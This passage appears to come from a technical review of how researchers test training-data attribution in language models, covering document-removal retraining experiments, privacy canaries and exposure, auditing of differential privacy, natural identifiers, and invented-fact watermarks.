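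Yu and colleagues reduce the problem in three ways. They retrain a control model without removing anything and measure each drop against it. They use the same eight seeds for the control and removal runs and average the differences. They choose only facts that the original model already answered correctly halfway through fine-tuning, to exclude correct answers that were just late fluctuations.

Seeds also affect the attribution scores, because researchers compute them from particular trained models. The TRAK method therefore averages over several models. On the ten-class images, its LDS was 0.355 with 100 independently trained models and still 0.329 with five, using 20 checkpoints from each.

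The number of runs a leave-one-out test needs depends on the size of the effect. If the log-odds of the answer vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ, and researchers train n models with the document and n without it, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). An effect δ is twice the standard error when n = 8σ²/δ². If σ is 0.5, detecting an invented document that adds 8 to the log-odds takes one model on each side, and detecting one of eight natural documents that add 1 each takes two. By the earlier rough estimate, the thousandth document about a natural fact adds 0.0002, and detecting that would take 50 million models on each side. Leave-one-out retraining is therefore impossible in practice for well-known facts, and only group removal is informative.

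### Fifty facts from FTRACE-TREX

Yu and colleagues tested whether using negative log-odds instead of cross-entropy as the loss for scoring documents also helps with real facts and in a retraining test. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, for 60,000 steps on the 1.56 million examples of FTRACE-TREX. Its accuracy on the benchmark's queries rose from 10.7% to 33.7%. The fine-tuned model correctly answered 8,437 queries that the pretrained model had got wrong, and the 50 test facts come from these.

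The 50 facts have 11,522 annotated supporting examples in total, or about 230 each, compared with the benchmark's average of 83.

Each attribution method ranked the whole training set for each fact. Yu and colleagues then went through the facts in turn, removing the next document in each fact's ranking and skipping any already removed, until they had removed 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522 documents. These totals were the same for every method, and the largest equals the number of annotated documents, about 0.7% of the corpus. For each set of removed documents, they restarted fine-tuning from the pretrained model with eight seeds, or with one to three seeds for BM25 and the annotated documents.

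The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the 50 facts. In "Log-odds, top 10", a document's score is the average of its ten highest token scores. The last two columns, both for the largest budget, give the share of annotated documents that each method selected and the drop on 5,797 other newly learned facts of the same relations, such as other people's employers.

| What was removed | 2,000 documents | 5,000 documents | 11,522 documents | Annotated documents included | Drop on other facts of the same relations |
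|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original score | 9 | 10 | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, original score | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds, top 10 | 20 | 32 | 46 | 28% | 13.9 |
| Grad-Dot, original score | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds, top 10 | 11 | 16 | 23 | 18% | 7.7 |
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| All annotated documents | 4 | 4 | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |

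Changing the loss helped all three gradient methods at every budget. At the largest budget, it raised TRAK's drop from 8 to 40 points, which Yu and colleagues report as a 4.9-fold improvement. Changing the loss and averaging only the top ten tokens raised Grad-Dot's drop from 7 to 23 points and EK-FAC's from 30 to 46. Almost all of this gain came from the loss. The top-ten averaging, which had been very useful on Yu and colleagues' invented facts, added 2 to 4 points to EK-FAC's drop and changed Grad-Dot's by between −6 and +3.

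The weak result for TRAK's original score is harder to reconcile with the 34% drop in the *TRAK* paper. Yu and colleagues used one model, whereas *TRAK* used an ensemble of ten. They also removed fewer documents and measured against the retrained control. Even after subtracting 14 points from the earlier drop to account for its missing control, it is more than twice theirs, so the ensemble probably matters a good deal.

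### Why most answers survived

The most surprising result, in the last row, is that removing every annotated supporting document for the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, with a standard error of 3. The control models answered about 43 of the 50 questions correctly on average, and models fine-tuned without any annotated statement of these facts still answered 38 or 39. Removing BM25's selection, which includes three quarters of the annotated documents, lowered accuracy by 15 points, with a standard error of 5. That isn't clearly different from the 9-point drop, or from the 23-point drop after removing Grad-Dot's selection.

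Yu and colleagues conclude that the documents that influence the retrained model are mostly not the annotated ones. They explain that many of the influential documents teach the answer pattern of a whole relation. In support of this, when they removed the documents that the log-odds methods ranked highest, accuracy also fell by 8 to 15 points on untargeted facts of the same relations, but by at most 4 points on facts of other relations. The drop on the 50 targeted facts was about three times as large as the drop on untargeted facts of the same relations, so the selections also contain something specific to each fact. After subtracting that same-relation drop, removing EK-FAC's selection lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 8 for the annotated documents.

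The *TRAK* paper gives an example of an answer pattern, in which a model might answer that a person from Korea is "Korean" after reading that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. The paper also suggests that a model can combine facts. If the model has read that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt, it can name the country of the largest pyramid, although neither sentence counts as support. Annotation errors could also contribute, but the paper expresses doubt that they explain so large a gap.

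Pretraining is another likely source. A fact counts as newly learned here if the pretrained model's first answer was wrong, so mT5-small may already have partly known some of the 50, as Akyürek and colleagues suspected of their own facts. Fine-tuning on other people's employers could then make a partly known employer the model's first answer. The retraining experiment can't separate the two explanations, because removing a document would cause the same drop whether it taught a pattern or drew out old knowledge.

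A further test could remove both the annotated documents and EK-FAC's selection. If either group can substitute for the other, accuracy should fall by much more than 46 points. If it falls by only slightly more than that, the annotated statements were not needed.

The findings also come from a single sample of 50 facts, with scores from one fine-tuned model. The standard errors account for variation between seeds but not for the choice of facts. A different sample, with fewer supporting documents per fact, might depend more on the annotated documents.

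Experiments that retrain on natural text have had similar difficulty with behaviours other than stating facts. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to look for the sources of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents cut toxic output by at most 10%. Removing half of the corpus cut it by 33% but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalizing particular tokens during pretraining worked much better, which suggests that whole documents were too coarse a unit.

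### A fact with only one source

Removal should work very differently on a fictional fact, because a model trained without any of the documents about Drosk can only guess where he was born. How often a guess is right depends on the relation. In the invented biographies with 200 birth cities, it is right about 0.5% of the time. For a real person's native language, a surname alone may be enough for a good guess, which is one more reason why real facts survive the removal of their sources.

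Yu and colleagues rely on this reasoning in CATT, but the retraining results in their paper are for FTRACE-TREX, where the facts are real.

The closest test found is in *DATE-LM*, where retraining without the best selection of ten examples per entity almost removed the false answer. But dozens of altered examples supported each false answer, so the test doesn't show what happens when a fact loses its only source. Meeus and colleagues left out unique records, but they measured the loss on the record itself, and a model can lose a memorized sentence without changing how it answers a reworded question.

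Retraining without a fact's documents would be useful even though the result seems obvious. It would show how far accuracy on that fact falls, and whether the model then gives a plausible guess or another invented fact. It would also show how much of an apparent success in tracing comes from the form of the answer, which the model learns from other injected documents.

### Known origin and causal effect in tabular models

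*From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) separates the origin of training data from its causal effect in a setting without language. A tabular foundation model predicts a missing column in a table from a few example rows, without further training on that table. Developers often pretrain such models entirely on artificial tables. Bouadi and colleagues used a program that generates artificial prediction tasks and records each task's kind of structure and whether it has missing values, a shift in the data between the example and test rows, or a misleading shortcut.

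They generated 5,000 tasks, trained a small model on them for 30,000 steps, and tested it on 22 real datasets. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, which for two classes is the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. They then ranked the tasks with four attribution methods, removed some, and retrained from scratch for the same number of steps.

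Removing the 5% of tasks that influence functions ranked highest lowered the mean ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs, and removing the lowest-ranked 5% raised it by 0.003. The drop from removing the highest-ranked tasks is nearly three standard deviations larger than the random average, which is decent evidence that the ranking found tasks that matter. But the effect didn't grow at 10%, where removing the highest-ranked tasks lowered the mean by 0.012 and removing random tasks lowered it by 0.004.

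Bouadi and colleagues could also check whether a method picks tasks with the expected origin. They made the real test data misleading with a shortcut and asked which pretraining tasks influenced the model's performance. "Enrichment" in the table is the share of shortcut tasks among the top 5%, divided by their share in the whole corpus. The last column compares removing the highest-ranked shortcut tasks with removing the same number of randomly chosen shortcut tasks.

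| Method | Drop after removing the top 10%, minus random removal | Enrichment in shortcut tasks | Drop within shortcut tasks, minus random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 1.60 | 0.030 |
| TracIn | 0.002 | 1.81 | 0.023 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 1.10 | 0.008 |
| Hidden-state similarity | −0.005 | 1.00 | −0.002 |

TracIn was best at finding tasks of the right origin, but influence functions were best at finding the tasks whose removal did damage. Similarly, on FTRACE-TREX, BM25 is better at finding documents with the right label, and EK-FAC is better at finding those that matter to the model. The gap between the methods is much smaller in Bouadi and colleagues' results, however. They give a standard deviation only for random removal, and the differences of 0.001 and 0.002 are well within it. Their summary also gives drops of 0.043 and 0.016 for the shortcut tasks, a difference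 of 0.027, while the table gives 0.030.

Even a complete record of where injected facts and other training items came from does not show which items the model needed, because two tasks with the same recorded origin can have very different effects on the model. Bouadi and colleagues also caution that the effect of removing an item depends on the training procedure and budget. Their scores were somewhat more reproducible when summed by type of origin. The rank correlation between repeated influence-function rankings rose from 0.85 for single tasks to 0.91 for types, presumably because similar tasks can replace one another. It would be reasonable to expect a similar gain from summing scores over documents that share a fact, though the study did not test facts and its largest corpus is tiny by the standards of language models.

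### What retraining costs

The main obstacle to retraining is the number of runs it takes. On FTRACE-TREX, Yu and colleagues tested three gradient methods in a total of ten versions, at three budgets with eight seeds, which took 240 runs. The control, BM25 and the annotated documents took about 20 more. All of these runs tested one set of 50 facts on a small model. Leaving out each of the 1.56 million examples in turn, with eight seeds, would take over 12 million runs.

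An LDS test requires 500 models under the protocol described above, but those models can be reused for any number of queries and attribution methods. Group removal requires new training runs for each new method or number of removed examples. Researchers can also estimate each example's effect without an attribution method, by regression on the results of models trained on random subsets. The *TRAK* paper treats this as a kind of oracle for the LDS, but says it may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. *DATE-LM* describes leave-one-out evaluation as computationally impractical for language models and considers the LDS infeasible for all but the smaller ones.

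In small fine-tuning experiments, retraining can take less compute than attribution. On CATT's largest corpora, which have 5,000 documents, Yu and colleagues needed 39 hours on one A100 graphics processor to compute scores for a single model with EK-FAC and related methods, while BM25 took seconds. Fine-tuning a model on CATT takes about 1,000 steps. Retraining once for each of the 50 facts, without that fact's documents, would take 50 such runs per seed. Those runs would almost certainly use less than the 2,426 GPU-hours that Yu and colleagues used to compute attribution scores.

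Suppose researchers invent 100 facts and want eight models trained with each fact and eight without it. Removing one fact at a time takes 800 runs, plus eight controls trained on all the facts. If each run instead includes a random half of the facts, 16 runs are enough, because every run provides evidence about all 100 facts. This works as long as the presence of one invented fact has little effect on the results for another.

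Instead of retraining, researchers can use unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to suppress certain knowledge and takes less compute. Matlin and colleagues consider it useful only for screening candidates. They cite evidence that the suppressed knowledge can return when the model trains on unrelated facts, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge. A model that seems to have forgotten a fact after unlearning may therefore behave differently from one that was never trained on the documents.

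### Pairs of models with and without insertions

Pairs of models such as Hubble's, in which one model is trained on web text with inserted documents and the other on the web text alone, apply group removal at the scale of pretraining. The second model's answers show what the first would have given if the researchers had left out all the inserted documents. For an invented person, comparing the two shows whether the insertions caused the knowledge. One pair can test hundreds of invented facts at once.

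Comparing one model trained with the documents to one trained without them can't show how much each document contributed when several contain the same fact. If a fact appears in 16 paraphrases, one attribution method might assign most of the effect to a single paraphrase and another might divide it evenly, and the comparison would be consistent with both. Randomly varying the number of copies, as the Hubble team did, gives the average effect of additional copies across many texts, but not the share of a particular copy. The difference between the two models also includes noise from their training runs, which is best estimated from the randomized texts that neither model read.

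Such a pair also provides no evidence about natural facts, because both models were trained on the same articles about Marie Curie. To test natural facts, researchers have to remove the relevant documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did with C4, and their search may miss some. If the retrained model still answers "Warsaw", they won't know whether the missed pages, an answer pattern or a lucky guess was responsible.

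## Canaries in privacy audits and natural sensitive data

Privacy researchers were adding invented text to training data several years before the term "fact tracing" was in use. They wanted to know whether a model trained on people's private emails would reveal their contents to strangers. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed the standard test in *The Secret Sharer*. They inserted a random string, called a canary, into the training data, trained the model as usual, and measured how much easier the string had become to guess.

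### Exposure

In their main example, the canary is the sentence "The random number is 281265017". The nine digits could have been any of a billion combinations. After training, Carlini and colleagues had the model score all billion versions of the sentence and sorted them from most to least likely. With 𝓡 for the set of possible secrets, the exposure of the canary is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2|\mathcal{R}| - \log_2(\text{rank of the true secret}).$$

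For nine digits, log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. If the true number ranks first, the second term is zero and the exposure is 29.9 bits, the highest possible value. At rank 1,000 it is 19.9 bits. At rank 500 million, the middle of the list, it is 1 bit, typical for a number the model has not memorized.

The inserted number ranked first in this experiment. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, 281265117, which differs by one digit. The next candidates were also small variations on the canary.

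Exposure values are comparable only between secrets of the same kind. The exposure of a four-digit code can never exceed 13.3 bits, however well the model has memorized it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses the measure on fine-tuned language models, repeats this warning. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) describes the use of exposure in audits of commercial systems and extends the idea to models that predict people's movements.

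Scoring every candidate is impractical for longer secrets. An auditor can score a random sample instead, but a sample of 1,000 candidates can't distinguish an exposure of 10 bits from one of 25. Carlini and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolated it, so some of their estimates are above the theoretical maximum.

Choosing the most likely digit at each step may not reproduce a secret, even one with high exposure. After the words "The random number is", the model's most likely next digit was 0, although the canary begins with 2. But an attacker can search for the most likely complete number. Carlini and colleagues' search algorithm recovered every nine-digit canary with an estimated exposure above 33 and none with an exposure below 31.

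They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, meaning that the model assigned about one in a thousand random phrases a probability at least as high. A canary inserted about once in a billion sequences showed no sign of memorization. By contrast, a small model trained repeatedly on 5 megabytes of news text fully memorized a canary that appeared only once in the text.

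### From detection rates to a bound on epsilon

Developers who want a guarantee against leaks can use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the randomized training procedure. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

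A small ε means strong protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The usual training method clips each record's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise. A proof then gives an upper limit on ε. That limit may be higher than necessary, or the code may contain a mistake, so auditors also attack the model to find a lower limit.

The attack is membership inference, which means guessing whether a particular record was in the training data. Let S be the set of trained models for which the attacker guesses "yes". The first probability in the definition is then the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of trained records that the attacker identifies. The second is the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of untrained records that the attacker wrongly flags. Rearranging gives

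$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose an auditor trains a model on 3,000 canaries and holds out another 3,000 of the same kind. An attack flags 2,250 of the trained canaries and 750 of the held-out ones, so the TPR is 75% and the FPR is 25%. Ignoring δ, ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1. A cautious auditor would allow for sampling error, for example by moving each rate two standard errors toward the other, to 73.4% and 26.6%, which lowers the bound to about 1.0.

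If the developers had claimed an ε of 0.5, the TPR could have been at most e^0.5 × 25%, or 41%, and the audit would have exposed a mistake in their proof or code. If they had claimed an ε of 4, the audit would be consistent with the claim, and the true ε would lie between 1 and 4. A low bound doesn't show that a model is safe, because a better attack or a different canary might have produced a higher one.

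The definition of differential privacy compares training runs that differ in one record, so early audits required many runs. A method from 2023 needs only one run, in which the auditor decides by coin flip whether to include each of many canaries, then counts how many of these decisions the attack guesses correctly. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this method on a language model with a proven ε of 4 and obtained a lower bound of about 1. They believe this was the first such audit of a language model to give a useful bound without training extra models or observing each training step.

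The proven privacy loss can be far larger than the measured one. Carlini and colleagues trained models with so little noise that the proven ε was a billion, too large to be a meaningful guarantee. Yet the exposure of their canary fell from 31 to about 3. Either the noise protected the data far better than the proven bound implies, or a single random number was not the best canary for detecting leakage.

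### Making a canary easier to detect

Research on canary design has mostly pursued the second possibility. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) notes that a stronger canary makes the attack more successful and raises the lower bound. For language models, it was unclear what a strong canary would look like. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) used tokens from the model's vocabulary that never occur in the training set, and left the search for better canaries to future work. On image classifiers, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) found that optimized canaries gave higher bounds than earlier ones, although less consistently when the proven ε was 1 or 2.

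Panda and colleagues argue that weak canaries have misled developers. Reports on large commercial models describe inserting random strings and finding little memorization, but outside researchers have extracted real training text from such models. These researchers find whatever text is easiest to extract, while the inserted strings are not necessarily easy to memorize.

Their own canary is a piece of ordinary text followed by a single secret token. Depending on the version, the secret is one of the rarest tokens in the training data, a token that rarely follows the one before it, or the token to which the model assigns the lowest probability. They added 1,000 canaries to a fine-tuning set of 36 million tokens. On a model with 500 million parameters, trained without differential privacy, their canaries gave a TPR of 49.6% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 4.2% for the earlier type of canary.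 In the formula above, these rates would correspond to bounds of 3.9 and 1.4. The attack was a threshold on the loss in both cases, so the choice of inserted text accounts for the whole difference.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, compared more kinds of canary, including real text. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on emails from Enron, the American energy company whose correspondence became public during a federal investigation. For each kind of canary, they trained on 3,000 examples and held back another 3,000. Only the first 60 tokens of each canary counted.

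| Canary | Construction |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 60 tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary |
| Rare pair | Two tokens that each occur once in the training data but never side by side, repeated 30 times |
| Templated personal data | "Hi, it's Kim Wells. I'm 55 years old", then an address, a job and a phone number, all random |
| Real emails | Emails from the same company that the researchers had set aside |
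| Half-real text | 30 tokens from a real email and 30 from the language model |
| Synthetic emails | Invented company emails that the language model wrote with its choice of words made more random than usual |

The synthetic emails were the easiest canaries to detect. One of the more ordinary ones reports that track maintenance has delayed a propane delivery to Midland by 18 hours, which is in effect an invented fact. Moderately random synthetic emails worked better than any other kind of canary when the goal was to make the model complete a canary from its first 50 tokens.

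More unusual canaries were not always easier to detect. Completely random tokens gave a weak signal unless the model trained on each canary 30 times. Mitchell and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a limited number of extra parameters and seems to lack the capacity to store pure noise. In a smaller model, the best degree of randomness rose with the number of adjustable parameters. With full fine-tuning, even random tokens became perfectly detectable after ten repetitions.

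In another test with that smaller model, Mitchell and colleagues added a little privacy noise and inserted each canary once. Only synthetic emails produced detection rates above the 75% and 25% in the example. An auditor using real emails would have seen no reason for concern.

The best canary also depends on what the attacker can see. *The Canary's Echo* studies attackers who see only text generated by the fine-tuned model, and finds that canaries designed for attacks on the model itself are not the best choice in that setting. Mitchell and colleagues agree in part. In their tests, the half-real canaries beat the synthetic emails under an older attack that counts pairs of neighbouring tokens in the generated text. The synthetic emails did better again when the team trained a second model on that text and attacked that model.

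### Secrets that people really typed

A real sensitive record may differ from a canary in its wording, number of copies and surrounding text. Carlini and colleagues worried that they were finding memorization only because they had planted the secrets, so they looked for real ones in the Enron emails. They trained a separate small model on the emails of each employee who had sent at least one credit card or social security number, and estimated the exposure of ten such numbers.

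The exposures ranged from 10 to 52 bits, far above the 1 bit expected of a number that a model has not memorized. The search algorithm extracted three of the ten numbers: two credit card numbers and one social security number. These results are good evidence that canaries reveal a real danger, at least for small models trained on one person's mail.

But these secrets are random digits in a predictable format, which makes them more like canaries than other natural data is. A message about someone's illness has no fixed list of alternatives, so its exposure is hard to define. The Hubble models also differed in how well they memorized the parts of a single invented biography, with separate patterns for occupations, email addresses and long random identifiers. Wei and colleagues conclude that a model may memorize one fact in a document and miss another, so a test on identifiers may not predict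 how well it memorizes the other details.

### Membership inference on ordinary text

Membership inference usually performs poorly on ordinary pretraining text. Panda and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues that found most of the attacks it tested on large language models ineffective, partly because such models are usually trained on each document only once. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) reports another 2024 result in which most attacks did no better than guessing.

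Earlier studies had reported much higher success, but with flawed comparisons. WikiMIA, a well-known benchmark, counts Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff as trained and later ones as untrained. A program could identify an article about an event after the cutoff as untrained from the dates alone, without consulting the model. An attack can therefore succeed by recognizing which of the two distributions an article comes from. Text search has a similar advantage in fact tracing, where it can find a document about an invented person by matching the rare name.

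Hubble avoids the problem because its inserted texts and the texts left out differ only by chance. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the probability that the best of four attacks scores a random inserted text above a random text left out, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
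|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from obscure old books | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Invented biographies | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Real exam questions | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A text that the model has read once is almost undetectable, whether real or invented, and a text with 64 copies is almost always detectable. The invented biographies fall between the two kinds of real text at 4 and 16 copies, so being invented doesn't seem to make a text easier to detect. The three sets differ in length and style, so the order of the rows can't be attributed to any one property.

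These results help explain why audits and tests on real text seem to disagree. Most ordinary documents probably resemble the first column. But a sensitive record that many websites have copied could resemble the last one, in which case a canary inserted once would understate its risk. The protection that differential privacy gives a record weakens quickly with copies. Leaving δ aside, removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing ten copies can change it by a factor of up to e^(10ε). With an ε of 0.5, these factors are 1.6 and 148. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend repeating some canaries to measure the risk to secrets that a small group of people share.

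### Hashes as ready-made canaries

Rossi and colleagues found a way to use natural text while keeping the controlled comparison. Web pages, particularly code repositories and programming forums, contain many strings that a computer generated by a known random process, such as cryptographic hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Rossi and colleagues call these strings natural identifiers. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format, which are almost certainly absent from the training data.

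The auditor takes a hash from the dataset, generates, say, 1,023 new ones, and ranks all 1,024 by the likelihood the model assigns them. A model that never trained on the real hash cannot distinguish it from the others, so it ranks the real one first once in 1,024 times on average. Rossi and colleagues found 293 natural identifiers in the validation and test portions of the Pile. A model trained on none of them would be expected to rank about 0.3 of them first, so even ten would be strong evidence of training. Each hash can contribute up to 10 bits of exposure.

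This allows auditors to examine a model that has already been trained, which is impossible with inserted canaries. Rossi and colleagues tested this on open models with public training data, and report identifying which parts of the data the models had trained on, with no false positives. They also obtained higher lower bounds on ε than the one-run method, using fewer canaries.

Content owners who insert random strings would have to hide them from human readers, and web crawlers might start discarding them. Natural identifiers don't need to be hidden and are harder to remove. Rossi and colleagues found thousands of them even in heavily filtered corpora.

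A natural hash appears in real web text at its real frequency, but its content is random, like that of an inserted random string. Natural identifiers therefore show whether a model trained on a dataset, but are much less informative about how it learns the meaning of the dataset's sentences.

### A watermark made of invented facts

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, replaced the random string with a plausible fact. A data watermark is text that an author adds to published material to prove later that a model trained on it. Their watermark describes the Heritage Pie, a fictional food from Argentina that contains pheasant, okra and papaya.

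A language model invented the name and, for each attribute, a list of plausible values from which the researchers drew one at random. Another language model then wrote varied documents about the pie. To detect the watermark, Cui and colleagues measure the trained model's loss on the correct statement and on 1,000 control statements with other values, such as "Heritage Pie is from France". With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the control losses, the test statistic is

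$$z=\frac{\text{loss on the watermark fact}-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the control losses average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the loss on the true statement is 2.9, then z is −2.2. If the model was not trained on text about the pie, z would fall below about −1.7 about 5% of the time. As with exposure, this is because such a model would not tend to assign lower loss to the values that the researchers drew at random.

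Cui and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters from scratch on 100 million tokens of web text. The watermark was detectable at every document length once they had inserted 256 documents, less than 0.1% of the data. Watermarks that gave the pie more attributes were easier to detect. A larger corpus weakened the signal, in line with Hubble's dilution result.

More varied wording also weakened it, although the difference shrank as Cui and colleagues added documents. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that varied biographies teach facts better, because the two tests measure different things. Cui and colleagues measured the loss on a short fixed sentence, and a model can lower that loss by memorizing repeated word patterns. The biography studies asked questions in a new form.

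They also continued training OLMo-7B on 100 million tokens that included 1,000 documents about the pie, and got a z of −5.4. After fine-tuning on trivia questions, z was −4.6, so most of the signal survived. When they asked the model about the pie, it gave the right attribute in 76.5% of its answers. A watermark owner could therefore use such questions to test a commercial chatbot that doesn't reveal its probabilities, which is impossible with a test based on loss. But they tested only one invented pie, the questions had the same format as the trivia training, and the pie documents made up roughly half a percent of the added text.

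The comparison with random strings tested whether the watermark would survive filtering. Cui and colleagues inserted three kinds of watermark into 10 million tokens: ten copies of a 10-character random string, 25 copies of a 100-token English passage, and 25 different documents about the pie.

| Filter | Random string | Repeated passage | Invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes long exact repetitions | Survives | About half removed | Survives |
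| Removes near-identical documents | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Looks for text with unusual frequency and loss | Detected | Detected | Survives |

Random strings survived the two standard filters because they were short. Cui and colleagues designed the third filter, which compares how often short word sequences occur with how well a language model predicts them. Both older watermarks stood out, while the documents about the pie looked like ordinary web text. This is decent evidence that invented facts resemble natural text on the surface. The researchers did not compare how well a model memorizes the three kinds of watermark under equal conditions, but they cite a 2024 study that incidentally found that models forget random strings faster than natural-language facts during later fine-tuning. If that holds generally, random canaries would be a poor guide to how long a model retains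 facts.

### Worst case and typical case

Carlini and colleagues recommend using canaries unlike anything else in the training data to approximate the worst case, and canaries that resemble the rest of the data to estimate average leakage. An auditor certifying a model should look for the worst case, because the guarantee has to cover the most unusual record in the dataset. Panda and colleagues point out that testing only real training data can systematically understate the worst-case risk.

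The same canary would mislead someone who wanted to know how often ordinary emails leak. Panda and colleagues' TPR of 49.6% applies to text they designed for easy detection, so it doesn't mean that an attacker could identify half of all users' records. The held-out real emails in Mitchell and colleagues' comparison would be a better sample for measuring typical leakage, and Mitchell and colleagues grant that canaries closer to the private data may do more to reassure users about data like theirs. Researchers would also have to match the frequencies of real records, since Hubble's results depended heavily on the number of copies.

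Choosing the most detectable canaries makes a privacy audit stricter, but choosing the most traceable injected facts makes a fact-tracing benchmark easier. A high score on such a benchmark is then weak evidence of how well an attribution method traces ordinary facts. The comparison is limited because these audits tested only whether the model had trained on a known text, not which document caused an answer.
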